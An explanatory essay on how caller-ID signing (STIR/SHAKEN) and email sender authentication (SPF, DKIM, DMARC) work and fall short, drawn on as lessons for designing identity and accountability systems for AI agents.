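# What caller ID and email authentication teach about identity systems for AI agents

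## Spoofing, and what an identity system has to do

Spoofing means presenting a phone number, an email domain or another identity without the right to use it. A scammer spoofs caller ID by making a bank's number appear on a customer's phone, and spoofs the bank's email domain by putting its address in the "From" line of an email. Telephone companies and email operators have spent about two decades building systems to stop this, but neither system yet covers all the traffic it was meant to cover. Standards bodies and researchers now want something similar for AI agents, which are programs that book, buy and send messages on somebody's behalf. They propose attaching identifiers called agent IDs to agents, with information about each agent and who is responsible for it.

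### Why nobody checked the sender

A telephone network can connect a call without any record of who placed it. As Computers Are Bad's *STIRred AND SHAKEN* (2023) explains, each switch along the route needs only the destination number, because the finished circuit carries voice in both directions. Phone companies later added a source number for billing, so that each carrier on the route could collect its share. Caller ID was added separately for the person answering, and the two fields can hold different numbers. A company with several call centres wants its main line to show on the customer's phone, whichever centre dialled, so the network lets business callers with the right equipment put any number in the caller ID field. *Toward Authenticated Caller ID Transmission*, by Tu, Doupé and colleagues, reports that SS7, the signalling system that telephone exchanges use among themselves, neither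 verifies the number when the first exchange declares it nor protects it from alteration on the way.

For decades this did little harm. There were few carriers, everyone could identify them, and any that misbehaved could be punished by law, as Peterson, Schulzrinne and Tschofenig explained in *Secure Telephone Identity Problem Statement and Requirements* (2014). Choosing the displayed number also required control of an SS7 switch, which Tu and colleagues describe as prohibitively expensive for individuals and small businesses.

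Voice over IP (VoIP), which carries calls over the internet, undid all of this. A VoIP firm could act as a customer on one call and a carrier on the next, and could operate from outside the country whose numbers it used. By 2010 websites were selling spoofing services, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Truth in Caller ID Act of 2010* (2010). In 2023 Computers Are Bad reported 931 conventional US carriers and 1,787 VoIP carriers, citing the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telephone regulator. The old trust between carriers could not extend to so many companies. Americans filed more than 3.5 million complaints about illegal calls in 2015, a figure Tu and colleagues cite.

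Peterson and colleagues divide the abuse into impersonation and anonymization. An impersonator wants to pass for somebody in particular. Some voicemail systems, for example, played messages without a password to anyone whose call appeared to come from the right number. A telemarketer who wants anonymity doesn't care whose number appears and may switch numbers at random, which defeats blocking and forces investigators to trace each call carrier by carrier. Checking caller ID should stop impersonation, but it does less about anonymity, because a robocaller can keep switching between real numbers if they are cheap and the seller never establishes who is buying. They wrote this in 2014, before anyone had deployed the system they were asking for.

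Email followed much the same course, though Thomas raised the problem as early as July 1974. *On the Problem of Signature Authentication for Network Mail* (1974) asked how the recipient of a message on the ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet, could be sure the name in the "From" field was authentic. Thomas proposed that each host computer reserve some connection points for its own authorised mail program. The receiving computer would mark mail from those points as authenticated, and readers would decide how far to trust the host that sent it.

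The email standard that came eight years later left such checks out. Under Postel's *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (1982), the sending computer issues a command naming the sender, and the receiving computer has no way to verify it. The protocol's stated objective was reliable and efficient transfer. As Free Software Magazine's *The history and future of SMTP* points out, that was a sensible priority when the hosts were few enough to recognise one another.

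Then businesses joined the network. Hambridge and Lunde (1999) estimated in *DON'T SPEW* that bulk email cost its sender about a hundredth of a cent per address, against roughly a dollar for a paper mailing. Advertisers prune a mailing list when each address costs a dollar, but hardly any bother at a hundredth of a cent, and forging the sender's address costs nothing extra. Nearly a decade later, Klensin (2008) still acknowledged in *SMTP*, the revised standard, that "even fairly casual users" could trick a naive recipient about where a message came from.

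Requiring the identity shown to match the line or account in use would block legitimate uses. Klensin called efforts of that kind "largely misguided", because people legitimately send mail on behalf of others or want replies to go elsewhere. Similarly, doctors phoning patients from their own mobiles want the office number to show, and domestic violence shelters disguise their numbers to protect residents. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce wanted the shelters' practice to stay lawful, so its bill banned false caller ID only where the caller intends to defraud or deceive. A useful check therefore has to establish whether the sender has a right to the identity shown, which is much harder than comparing two numbers. A ban would not be enough on its own, because, as Peterson and colleagues observed, the people spoofing numbers were already committing other crimes.

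### Signatures, certificates and certificate authorities

Thomas had considered passwords in 1974 and rejected them, partly because every pair of hosts would need its own, which meant N × N passwords for N hosts. The cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman soon found a way to avoid this. Saltzer's *On Digital Signatures* (1977) described their idea as authentication of messages without any prior private agreement between sender and receiver. Each party holds two mathematically linked keys, keeping the private key secret and giving the public key to anyone who asks.

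Suppose a clinic wants patients to know that a call showing its number really comes from the clinic. In the RSA method, with toy numbers, its public key might be the pair (33, 3) and its private key 7. The clinic's software boils the details of the call down to a short number called a hash; say it is 5. To sign, the software raises 5 to the power of the private key and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33:

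5⁷ = 78,125, which leaves a remainder of 14.

The signature is 14, and it travels with the call. The receiving side uses only the public key:

14³ = 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5.

That matches the hash, so whoever signed held the private key, and nobody has changed the details since. If someone had altered the phone number on the way, the hash would be different (with realistic sizes) and the check would fail. A forger could easily work out the 7 here by factoring 33 into 3 × 11, but this is impractical with real keys, which are hundreds of digits long. The call details stay readable because signing doesn't encrypt them.

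One gap remains. A scammer can generate a key pair too, and announce that it belongs to the clinic. A certificate closes the gap: it is a signed statement, from an organisation called a certificate authority, that a given public key belongs to a given party. Tu and colleagues set out how an authority might issue one for a phone number:

1. The clinic sends the authority its phone number and its public key.
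2. The authority picks a random number, encrypts it with that public key, and sends the result to the clinic's phone number through the ordinary telephone network.
3. The clinic decrypts the random number with its private key and returns it. Only someone who receives messages at that phone number and also holds the private key can do this.
4. The authority signs a statement containing the phone number, the public key and an expiry date. That statement is the certificate.

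When the clinic calls, it signs the call details together with the current time, so that a thief cannot reuse an old signature for long. The receiving side first checks the certificate with the authority's public key, then checks the call's signature with the clinic's public key. It needs to know only the authority's key in advance, which is how a web browser can check a site it has never visited. The drawback is that the scheme depends on the authority's test, which here establishes control of a phone number but not that the people answering the phone are doctors.

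### Four questions that people run together

A signature partly identifies a message's sender by showing which key signed it. Authentication means checking that an identity claim is true.

The authority vouches for the clinic, so the clinic's certificate is only as reliable as the authority's checks. Thomas made the same point in 1974, when he wrote that an authenticated name was only as good as the sending host's own procedures for identifying its users. He left readers to decide whether to trust the host.

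Authorization is the question of whether the sender may do what it is attempting, and knowing who the sender is does not answer it. A call centre that dials on the clinic's behalf and identifies itself correctly still needs the clinic's permission to show the clinic's number. The voicemail systems that played messages to anyone showing the right caller ID were wrong both to accept an identity that nobody had checked and to treat it as permission.

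The checks above cannot show whether the sender is honest. A fraudster who sets up a company, rents a number in its name and signs every call will pass all of them. The checks do prevent the fraudster from posing as the clinic and make it somewhat harder to disappear afterwards, but a patient who reads "verified" as "trustworthy" has misunderstood what they establish.

### The parts of an identity system

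Any identity system needs an issuer, a credential that carries the claim, a path for the credential to travel, a relying party that decides how to act on it, and a body that can revoke it. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposed rules, describes all five in STIR/SHAKEN, the standards phone companies use to sign caller ID on internet-based networks.

| Part | Its job | In US signed caller ID |
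|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Checks applicants and gives out credentials | Eleven approved certification authorities |
| Credential | Lets the holder prove an identity claim | A certificate naming a phone company, which expires and needs renewal |
| Carrier path | Takes the signed claim from sender to recipient | The caller's phone company, any companies in between, and the recipient's |
| Relying party | Decides what to do with the call | The recipient's phone company, then the person who answers |
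| Revoking body | Withdraws credentials from those who abuse them | A Governance Authority, which sets the terms, and a Policy Administrator, which enforces them |

This certificate names a phone company, whereas the one in the clinic example named a phone number. The company states how well it knows the caller, and recipients have to rely on that statement. Each part depends on someone doing their job properly, and the FCC acknowledges that its measures are "only as effective as the voice service providers that implement them."

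### AI agents, and who wants to know about them

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) treat agency as a matter of degree. A system is more agentic the more it pursues distant goals by taking actions itself, without people stepping in or specifying the method. They call a system an AI agent if it is fairly agentic in this sense, which includes a language model that can search for flights, compare them and buy a ticket, but not an image classifier.

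Several parties are involved in such a purchase. A developer built the system, a deployer runs it and offers it to customers, and a user gave the instruction. The person or organisation the agent acts for is its principal, here the traveller. The deployer can generally see everything the agent does, as Chan and colleagues note, while the airline sees only the requests that reach its website. The airline therefore has to work out from those requests, or from any identity sent with them, whether it is dealing with a customer's assistant or a nuisance, and whom to contact if the booking goes wrong. A payment firm has the narrower concern that the traveller may later dispute the charge, in which case it will want evidence that the traveller allowed this agent to make this payment.

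Governments care about identity because somebody has to answer for the damage an agent causes. Chan and colleagues argue that enforcers will need ways to identify people who use agents maliciously. They also point out that one agent might provide both financial and legal services, which different regulators usually oversee.

A model's name does little to identify which agent acted, because two instances of the same model can have different tools and instructions, and an agent can start other agents to handle parts of a task. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from the US standards agency, treats identification and authentication as separate topics. It asks basic questions about both, such as whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only as long as a task, and who issues, updates and revokes its keys. The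 paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session notice, and NIST plans a demonstration project.

Phone companies and email operators have already faced versions of these questions at scale, with criminals working against them. Their experience is probably the closest thing to evidence about what happens after somebody publishes an identity standard. It may not fully apply to AI agents, because an agent, unlike a phone call, can start others, and people may expect its developer to answer for what it does, as they don't expect a telephone's manufacturer to answer for what a caller says. With those differences in mind, this section considers what the two slow and partial rollouts predict for agent IDs.

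Email authentication began rolling out before caller ID authentication. SPF, a published list of the servers allowed to send mail for a domain, came out in April 2006, and DKIM, a signature that a domain adds to its messages, followed in May 2007. DMARC, which ties both to the visible sender address, appeared in 2015 as an informational document and became a proposed internet standard only in May 2026, as Azad recounts in *DMARCbis Is Published*. Members of Congress introduced a bill against deceptive caller ID in 2006, and the problem statement by Peterson and colleagues came out in September 2014. In 2018, engineers standardised how a call carries its signature. The FCC issued its first caller ID authentication order in 2020. It extended signing duties in 2022 to the companies that bring foreign calls into the country, and in 2023 to some of the companies that pass calls along within it.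 In May 2026 it proposed more rules, partly to close what it calls "implementation loopholes".

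## How signed caller ID works

Under STIR/SHAKEN, the caller's phone company attaches a signed statement to a call as it enters the network, and the recipient's phone company checks the statement when the call arrives. Suppose the clinic from the earlier example phones a patient, but this time its phone company signs the call, as happens on real US calls.

### Checking the caller

The call starts with an INVITE message in the Session Initiation Protocol (SIP), which internet-based phone networks use for signalling. The INVITE's "From" line contains the calling number. The caller's side fills in this line, which makes it trivial to spoof, according to Brown and Grubbs in *STIR/SHAKEN*, a 2024 talk on the system's privacy flaws.

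*Authenticated Identity Management in the Session Initiation Protocol (SIP)* (Peterson, Jennings and colleagues, 2018) sets out what the phone company checks before it signs. The company confirms that it has the authority to sign for the number. It authenticates the caller, for instance with the login that the clinic's phone system uses to register on the network, and decides whether this customer may use this number. It also checks that the time on the INVITE is within a minute of its own clock.

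Often a phone company can't complete all of this. The FCC (2020) noted that a company may serve a household directly, or several firms may stand between it and the caller. Calls also arrive from networks that don't authenticate callers. SHAKEN, the industry's specification for applying the standard, therefore lets the signing company state how much it knows by choosing one of three attestation levels. Wendt and Barnes (2019), in *Personal Assertion Token (PASSporT) Extension*, present these levels as an interim measure for a telephone network still in transition.

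### Attestation levels A, B and C

An attestation level is the signing company's own statement about its direct customer and that customer's right to use the number. The FCC takes its definitions of the levels from a standard published by the Alliance for Telecommunications Industry Solutions (ATIS), a trade body.

To give a call level A, or full attestation, the signing company must be responsible for putting the call onto the IP network. It must also have a direct, authenticated relationship with the customer, be able to identify that customer, and have verified that the customer is associated with the number on display. The clinic's call qualifies when the clinic uses a number that the signing company assigned to it.

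Level B, or partial attestation, applies when the phone company put the call onto the IP network and can identify its customer, but has not verified the customer's association with the number. For example, a call centre might ring patients on the clinic's behalf, using its own phone company and showing the clinic's number. That phone company knows the call centre, but the clinic's number came from a different company. According to an ATIS text on the site of GlobalSpec, which sells technical standards, a phone company often can't verify the association in such cases from its own records.

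A phone company signs a call at level C, or gateway attestation, when it has no relationship with the caller. For example, an airline's call centre in Manila might show the airline's US number on calls that enter the country through a gateway company. The gateway company knows which foreign carrier handed over the call but nothing about who made it. The standard also allows level C when a company can't meet the conditions for A or B for another reason.

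Only an A amounts to a claim that nobody has spoofed the number, but a B or a C isn't evidence of spoofing. The call centres in both examples are doing legitimate work, so a recipient who rejected every call rated below A would lose calls that people want.

According to ATIS's *A Framework for SHAKEN Attestation and Origination Identifier* (2020), the "customer" in these definitions is typically the phone company's subscriber, who may be a reseller and not the person or business using the phone. A company can therefore know its customer, as the definitions require, without knowing who is talking.

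### Inside the token

The signed statement is a PASSporT, short for Personal Assertion Token, a format that Wendt and Peterson (2018), in *PASSporT*, defined. With invented values, the token for the clinic's call might decode to this:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| typ | passport | The kind of token |
| alg | ES256 | The signature method, which does the job RSA did in the earlier toy example |
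| ppt | shaken | The token includes SHAKEN's two extra fields, attest and origid |
| x5u | The address of a file at carrier.example | Where to download the signing company's certificate |
| attest | A | The attestation level |
| dest | 12025550178 | The number the clinic dialled |
| iat | 1788273000 | The time of the call in seconds since the start of 1970, here 14:30 UTC on 1 September 2026 |
| orig | 12025550143 | The calling number |
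| origid | 7c2f9e10-4b8d-4f6a-9a35-1d0e6b52c8f4 | A code from which the signing company can work out where in its network the call began |

The first four fields form the token's header and the other five its payload. The signer and verifier must produce identical text, since one stray space would change the hash and make a genuine call fail verification. The standards therefore put the fields in alphabetical order, forbid spaces, and remove plus signs and dashes from phone numbers. The specification's own 2019 example wrongly put the time in quotation marks, an error that Wendt and Barnes (2026) correct in a draft replacement.

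To sign, the company's software converts the header and the payload into strings of letters, digits and a few symbols, and joins the two strings with a full stop. It hashes the result, signs the hash with the company's private key and adds the signature at the end. The software then puts the finished token in a line of the INVITE called the Identity header, and the company sends the call.

The company signs the token but does not encrypt it, so anyone who holds the token can decode it into readable fields without a key. The public key only serves to check the signature. Official descriptions sometimes get this wrong. In May 2026 the FCC wrote of companies "encrypting certain information about the call" and of a public key that recipients use to "decrypt" it. Wendt and Peterson themselves refer in one place to the token's "encryption algorithm".

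The signed token affects the patient's privacy because it gives every phone company on the route cryptographic proof that a phone company vouched for a call from the clinic's number to the patient's. Those companies could already read both numbers in the INVITE, but anyone could have faked them. Brown and Grubbs argue that this proof makes call logs easier to verify once stolen, and so more worth stealing. They surveyed 29 phone companies and found that companies log the tokens for weeks or months.

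The origid field poses a milder version of the same risk. If a company used one code for all the clinic's calls, outsiders could group those calls. Wendt and Barnes recommend a new code for each call, so that only the company that generated the codes can link the calls.

### From one network to the next

Companies in the middle of the route pass along the INVITE with its Identity header, but older, non-IP parts of the network can't carry the header, and any of these companies could delete it. Peterson, Jennings and colleagues accept this as a limit of the design, which lets honest callers prove their number but can't guarantee that the proof arrives.

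When the INVITE reaches the patient's phone company, its software goes through five steps:

1. It confirms that it can handle this type of token.
2. It takes the calling number from the INVITE.
3. It downloads the certificate from the address in the token, unless it already has a copy, and makes sure that it trusts the authority that issued it.
4. It checks that the call is fresh, with sixty seconds as the recommended limit, and that the certificate was valid at the time.
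5. It checks the signature against the details of the call.

The second step is needed even though the token also contains the calling number. If a scammer copied the clinic's token onto a call showing a bank's number, software that read only the token would find a valid signature and pass the call. Checking the signature against the number in the INVITE catches the copied token, because the signature doesn't match the bank's number.

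The signature also covers the dialled number. Otherwise, somebody who receives a call from the patient could copy its token, ring the patient's voicemail within the minute, and appear to be the patient. Call forwarding weakens this protection, because a forwarded call legitimately arrives at a phone whose number isn't the one in the token, and the verifier can't reliably tell forwarding from copying.

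None of these steps checks whether the attestation level is correct. The verifier compares the two phone numbers and the time with the call, but it has nothing to compare the "A" with. The signature shows that the letter hasn't changed since the clinic's phone company signed it, but not whether the company had grounds for choosing it. Companies sometimes sign with an A when the call doesn't qualify for one.

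### What appears on the patient's phone

The standard lets each company decide what to do with a call that passes or fails the signature check. Peterson, Jennings and colleagues warn against assuming that a message with a valid signature is a good one. According to the FCC, companies feed the result of the check into the analytics software that helps them decide which calls to block or label.

The result can also be shown to the person being called. In ATIS's design, a separate piece of software uses the result to determine what the phone should display. ATIS (2018) published guidelines for displaying verified caller ID uniformly. A phone might show a tick, the word "verified" or a warning label beside the number, or show the number as it would have before STIR/SHAKEN.

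People can easily read too much into a tick, because "who is calling" can mean three things. The phone company signs for the number. The name is text that some phones display, and a SIP call can include one in the "From" line next to the number. The caller's identity is the actual person or organisation. ATIS calls this "real-world identity", and it involves such things as a legal name, a postal address or government-issued identifiers.

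The token in the table above contains no name. The signing company may check the display name against a list of names it accepts from that customer, but the standard doesn't require it to. A fraudster could therefore rent a number legitimately, enter the clinic's name in the display field, and make a call whose number qualifies for an A. If the patient's phone showed that name next to a tick, the patient would reasonably assume the tick covered both the name and the number.

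The token also doesn't identify the caller. The phone company must be able to identify its customer before it can give an A or a B, but it sends only the letter. Brown and Grubbs state on a slide that STIR/SHAKEN is "NOT" an identity system for callers. In October 2025, the FCC proposed requiring a company that passes an A-level result to a customer's phone to also send verified information about the caller's identity.

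### How a company gets permission to sign

In the United States, the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority controls who can get a certificate by setting the rules for getting and losing credentials. The telecom industry set it up in 2018 under ATIS and still runs and pays for it. The Governance Authority selects a Policy Administrator, currently a company called iconectiv, to apply the rules.

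The Policy Administrator issues each approved phone company a service provider code token. Despite the name, this has nothing to do with any particular call. It is a pass that allows the company to request certificates. According to the FCC, an applicant needs three things:

- a current revenue form on file with the FCC;
- an operating company number, which is an industry code for phone companies;
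- a listing in the Robocall Mitigation Database, the register in which a phone company must appear before others may accept its calls, along with a certification that it has implemented STIR/SHAKEN or follows the FCC's rules on limiting robocalls.

The company shows its pass to a certification authority that the Policy Administrator has approved, and receives a certificate. Certificates expire, and the company has to show the pass again to renew, so a company whose pass has been revoked can't get a new certificate.

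More than 1,900 phone companies had joined by the end of 2025, according to the annual report of the STI-GA, the Governance Authority. Over 550 of them joined that year, after the FCC began requiring companies to sign with their own certificates. Before then, a company could have its calls signed with a contractor's certificate, and the signature identified the contractor. Companies may still hire somebody to run the software, and 45% of those Brown and Grubbs surveyed use a third party for signing or verifying. But the phone company must choose the attestation level itself and use its own certificate.

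When the patient's phone company accepts the clinic's call, it trusts the Policy Administrator to have let in only companies that meet the conditions, and the certification authority to have given the certificate to the right company. It has to trust the clinic's phone company for everything about the clinic, because nobody else in the chain has dealt with the clinic.

The FCC and the Governance Authority differ on how carefully the upper links vet applicants. The FCC says the conditions for a pass don't include checking whether the applicant is a legitimate business. It also complains that the Governance Authority has published no written policy for selecting certification authorities. The Governance Authority reports that several firms applied to become certification authorities in 2025 and that none got through its "rigorous review process". Both accounts can be true, since a review can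 be strict without a published policy, but outsiders have little means of judging such a review.

Brown and Grubbs criticise the Policy Administrator as a single point of failure. The 2025 federal government shutdown was a mild example. The Policy Administrator vets applicants against FCC databases, and when some of these went offline and others became outdated, it had to freeze new approvals until the government reopened.

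### Why the phone company vouches

The clinic could sign its own calls, as it did in the earlier example. Peterson, Jennings and colleagues wrote that this would be more secure, because the proof would run from one end of the call to the other, but they doubted that it was practical. One person may make calls from a mobile, a laptop and a tablet, and each device would need its own key or a safe way to share one. A phone company already authenticates its customers' devices to provide service, and can sign for all of them with a single certificate. Designers of agent IDs face a similar choice between a key for every agent and a key for the firm that runs them.

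The drawback of this convenience depends on what the certificate covers. In the 2018 standard's worked example, the signer's certificate covers a block of a thousand phone numbers, and the recipient's software can check that the calling number falls inside the block. US certificates name only the phone company, so, as Computers Are Bad pointed out in 2023, a recipient can't check whether the company that signed has any connection with the number it signed for. Another phone company in the system, with no connection to the clinic, could sign a call from the clinic's number with an A, and the signature would verify. An A is a promise, and the signature identifies the company that made it so that others can hold that company to account.

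Some engineers want to go back to tying the proof to the number. *VESPER Use Cases* (2025), a draft from the IETF, the internet's main standards body, argues that it is still unclear who is responsible for a call and whether the details about the caller are authentic. Under its proposal, somebody would vet the business or person entitled to each phone number, and a certificate would link the two. Recipients could then check the link themselves, but somebody would have to vet far more parties than 1,900 phone companies.

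## How email sender authentication works

Email authentication works without vetting senders. The owner of a domain such as clinic.example publishes a list of its mail servers and its public keys, and any mail provider can look them up when a message arrives. Three standards, SPF, DKIM and DMARC, were needed to make this useful, because SPF and DKIM alone don't protect the sender address that the reader sees.

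### Two sender addresses

An email has two sender addresses, much as a paper letter has a return address on the envelope and a letterhead inside. When the clinic's mail server connects to the patient's, it first gives the envelope address, in a command called MAIL FROM. If the message can't be delivered, the failure notice goes to that address. The other, the From address, is a line in the message itself, and most mail programs show only this one, as Länge, Ballreich and colleagues explain in *From Matrix to Metrics*.

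The two addresses can differ for good reasons. If the clinic hires a company to send appointment reminders, the company may put its own address on the envelope so that it receives the failure notices, while patients see the clinic's address. But the basic mail protocol checks neither address, so a scammer can put a real address on the envelope and the clinic's address in the From line. A receiver who checks only the envelope will find nothing wrong.

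### SPF lists the permitted servers

SPF stands for Sender Policy Framework. The clinic publishes its list in the Domain Name System (DNS), the public directory in which computers look up the details of a domain name. Only someone who controls a domain can change its DNS entries. Adapted from an example that Kitterman (2014) gives in *Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in Email*, the clinic's entry might read:

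`v=spf1 mx a:colo.clinic.example/28 -all`

The term "mx" permits the servers that receive the clinic's mail to send mail for the clinic too. The next term permits a block of sixteen internet addresses, including that of colo.clinic.example, and "-all" rules out every other server.

When a message arrives, the receiver notes the internet address of the sending server and the domain in the envelope address. It fetches that domain's SPF entry and reads the terms from left to right until one matches. A match with a permitted server gives a "pass", and a match with "-all" gives a "fail". A domain owner who isn't sure the list of permitted servers is complete can end the entry with "~all", which gives a "softfail" and means that the server is probably not authorised, or with "?all", which leaves open whether the server is authorised.

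A receiver must return an error if an SPF entry contains more than ten terms that need further DNS lookups, and an organisation that uses many outside mailing firms can hit this limit. An entry can also be too broad, because anyone who can send mail from a network it lists gets a pass for the domain. Herr and Levine (2026), in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, report that receivers enforced SPF so laxly in the past that many domain owners published extremely broad entries.

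Engineers have never fully agreed about SPF. Wong and Schlitt (2006) published the first specification, *Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in E-Mail*, as an experiment, with a note that there was no general technical consensus. The group that revised DMARC considered dropping SPF from it but couldn't agree on whether to do so.

### DKIM signs the message

DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) uses the kind of key pair described earlier. The clinic keeps the private key on its mail server and publishes the public key in DNS. For each outgoing message, the server hashes the body and some of the header lines, including the From line, and signs the result. It then adds a header line containing the signature, the signing domain (labeled "d"), and a selector (labeled "s") that identifies one of that domain's keys.

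Suppose a DKIM signature has the labels d=clinic.example and s=reminders. The receiver fetches the public key from reminders._domainkey.clinic.example and checks the signature against the message. A pass means that somebody with the matching private key signed the message and nobody has changed the signed parts since. A signed phone call offers less protection because its token covers the two phone numbers and the time, but not what anyone says.

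Selectors let one domain have many keys. *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011) suggests naming selectors after offices, months or individual users. A domain owner can also give an advertising firm its own key for a limited time. The clinic could do this for the company that sends its reminders, and delete the public key from DNS when the contract ends.

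DKIM leaves two gaps. First, the signing domain doesn't have to match the From line. Crocker and colleagues deliberately separated who signed a message from who wrote it, so that an internet provider or a mailing service could take responsibility for mail it handles. Second, as Länge and colleagues point out, when a signature is missing, the receiver can't tell whether somebody forged the message or the real sender doesn't use DKIM.

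### DMARC compares the domains

DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) connects both checks to the From line. The receiver checks whether any domain that passed SPF or DKIM aligns with the domain in the From address. Under relaxed alignment, the two must share an organisational domain, usually the name the organisation registered, so mail signed by news.clinic.example aligns with a From address at clinic.example. Under strict alignment, the two domains must be identical. The domain owner chooses which rule applies, and Herr and Levine report that nearly all owners find relaxed alignment sufficient.

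A message passes DMARC if at least one aligned domain has passed SPF or DKIM. Suppose a scammer owns attacker.example and has set up SPF and DKIM for it correctly. The scammer puts a clinic's address in the From line and emails a patient to ask for card details. On the same day, mailer.example, a company the clinic hired, sends the patient a genuine reminder.

| | Forged message | Genuine reminder |
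|---|---|---|
| Visible From address | appointments@clinic.example | appointments@clinic.example |
| Envelope address | bounces@attacker.example | bounces@mailer.example |
| SPF result | Pass for attacker.example | Pass for mailer.example |
| DKIM result | Pass for attacker.example | Pass for clinic.example |
| Domain aligned with clinic.example | None | The DKIM domain |
| DMARC result | Fail | Pass |

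The forged message passes SPF because it comes from a server on the scammer's list. It passes DKIM because the scammer signed it with their own key. That signature covers the false From line, but it only proves that nobody has changed the line since the scammer signed it. The message fails DMARC because the From line names clinic.example, while SPF and DKIM passed for attacker.example, which belongs to a different organisation.

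The scammer can't get round this by naming the clinic's domain elsewhere in the message. If the scammer puts clinic.example on the envelope, the receiver checks the clinic's SPF list and doesn't find the scammer's server. If the scammer puts d=clinic.example in the signature, the receiver fetches the clinic's public key, and the signature doesn't match it.

The genuine reminder passes even though an outside company sent it, because the clinic gave that company a signing key. Herr and Levine note that a domain owner has no generally accepted way to publish a list of other domains that may sign on its behalf. The clinic therefore has to let the company sign in the clinic's name. This way, DMARC still allows one party to send mail on behalf of another, which Klensin wanted to protect.

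Relaxed alignment treats an organisation as a single unit, so anyone who controls the DNS entries for evil.clinic.example can send mail that passes as clinic.example, unless the clinic asks for strict alignment. DMARC checks only the domain, so it can't show which person at the clinic wrote the message. It also doesn't stop a scammer from registering a domain that looks like the clinic's.

### None, quarantine and reject

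To use DMARC, the clinic adds another DNS entry, at _dmarc.clinic.example:

`v=DMARC1; p=none; rua=mailto:reports@clinic.example`

The "p" value is the policy, which expresses what the owner wants receivers to do with mail that fails:

- **none**: the owner states no preference, and receivers treat the message as they otherwise would;
- **quarantine**: the owner considers the message suspicious, and receivers typically put it in the spam folder;
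- **reject**: the owner considers the use of its domain invalid, and asks receivers to refuse the message.

A domain is at enforcement if it and its subdomains all have a policy of quarantine or reject. Subdomains are included because an owner can set a separate policy for them. Länge and colleagues warn that if the clinic set the policy to reject for its main domain but to none for its subdomains, a scammer could invent support.clinic.example and send email from it.

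All three policies are requests, and receivers make the final decision. They may also refuse a message that passes. Herr and Levine forbid receivers to reject a failing message solely because the owner's policy is reject. A receiver with no other evidence should treat the message as if the policy were quarantine, because genuine mail can fail after passing through a forwarding service or a mailing list.

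For the same reason, they advise against a reject policy for domains whose users might post to mailing lists. Länge and colleagues worked from the 2015 specification and assessed policies by how well they stop spoofing, and they recommend that domain owners generally aim for reject. A bank could largely follow both recommendations by sending account notices from one domain with a reject policy and giving its staff addresses at another. A small clinic that uses one domain for everything has to choose between weaker protection against spoofing and the risk of losing genuine mail.

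### Reports, and the senders an owner forgot

The "rua" value in the clinic's entry is an address for aggregate reports. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC) Aggregate Reporting* (Brotman, 2026) specifies these as files that mail receivers send to domain owners, usually once a day. A report groups messages by sending server. For each group, it gives the number of messages, the SPF and DKIM results, whether the domains aligned, and what the receiver did with the mail. If the receiver departed from the owner's policy, the report includes a reason, such as evidence that the mail came through a mailing list.

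The first four columns below use invented figures to show what the clinic might find in one day's report. The clinic has to supply the last column itself.

| Sending server | Messages | SPF aligned | DKIM aligned | Who it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 192.0.2.10 | 1,840 | Yes | Yes | The clinic's own mail server |
| 198.51.100.25 | 310 | No | No | A survey firm that one department hired years ago |
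| 203.0.113.9 | 95 | No | No | Nobody knows; probably a scammer |

The survey firm and the scammer look alike in the report because both use the clinic's address without passing any aligned check. If the clinic had started with a reject policy, it would have asked receivers to refuse the survey along with the scam, so owners usually start with a policy of none. Herr and Levine write that in all but the simplest setups, an owner can overlook a server or not know about an arrangement with an outside sender. The owner uses the reports to find these senders, sets up SPF or DKIM for them, and only then moves to enforcement.

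This can take many months, depending on how often the organisation sends mail. If an outside firm sends the clinic's flu-jab reminders once a year, the clinic might not discover the firm until the following autumn. For a domain whose users might post to mailing lists, Herr and Levine want at least a month at none, then an equally long period at quarantine, before any move to reject. Some owners never move to reject, and if a domain stays at none, its policy doesn't protect recipients.

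The reports don't cover all mail. Receivers don't have to send them, and some decline because of the cost or out of concern for their users' privacy. Some receivers also refuse mail as soon as it fails SPF, before the sending server has transmitted the message. They never see the From line, so they can't include the attempt in a report. Refusing mail this early can also block a genuine message that would have passed DMARC through its DKIM signature.

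Many domain owners have an outside firm read their DMARC reports. Under the standard, a receiver sends reports to another organisation's domain only if that organisation has published a DNS entry agreeing to take them. Otherwise, somebody could name a stranger's address in a DMARC entry, send out a mass of mail that fails the DMARC check, and flood that address with reports.

STIR/SHAKEN, as described above, includes no comparable report that would show the clinic who else is displaying its phone number.

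### The revision of May 2026

An industry group that included Google, Microsoft, PayPal and Yahoo wrote the 2015 DMARC specification outside the IETF's standards process. In 2026, the IETF replaced it with three standards-track documents: RFC 9989 for the core protocol, RFC 9990 for aggregate reports and RFC 9991 for reports on individual failed messages. Large mail providers had already used reject policies for about ten years, so standards-track status mostly formalized existing practice. Most receivers refuse to send the reports on individual messages because these can reveal what people wrote.

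The revision changed how receivers find an organisational domain. In mail.clinic.co.uk, for example, the organisational domain is clinic.co.uk, but nothing in the name shows that unrelated people can register names under co.uk. The 2015 specification had receivers consult a list of such endings, called a public suffix list. It didn't require any particular list or say how often to update it, so two receivers could reach different answers about the same message.

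Receivers now search DNS directly, in what engineers call a tree walk. For an address at a.mail.clinic.example, the receiver looks for a DMARC entry at these names in turn:

1. a.mail.clinic.example
2. mail.clinic.example
3. clinic.example
4. example

The organisational domain is normally the shortest name that has an entry. A new "psd" tag lets the operator of an ending such as co.uk mark it as shared, and lets an organisation mark its own domain as the top. The receiver makes at most eight queries, so an attacker can't overload it with a domain name made of hundreds of parts.

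The tree walk needs no outside list, but its result depends on correct DNS entries. If the operator of a shared ending published a DMARC entry without the tag, receivers could treat all domains under that ending as one organisation's, so unrelated domains would align with one another. Receivers that still use the old method may also get different results from those that have switched.

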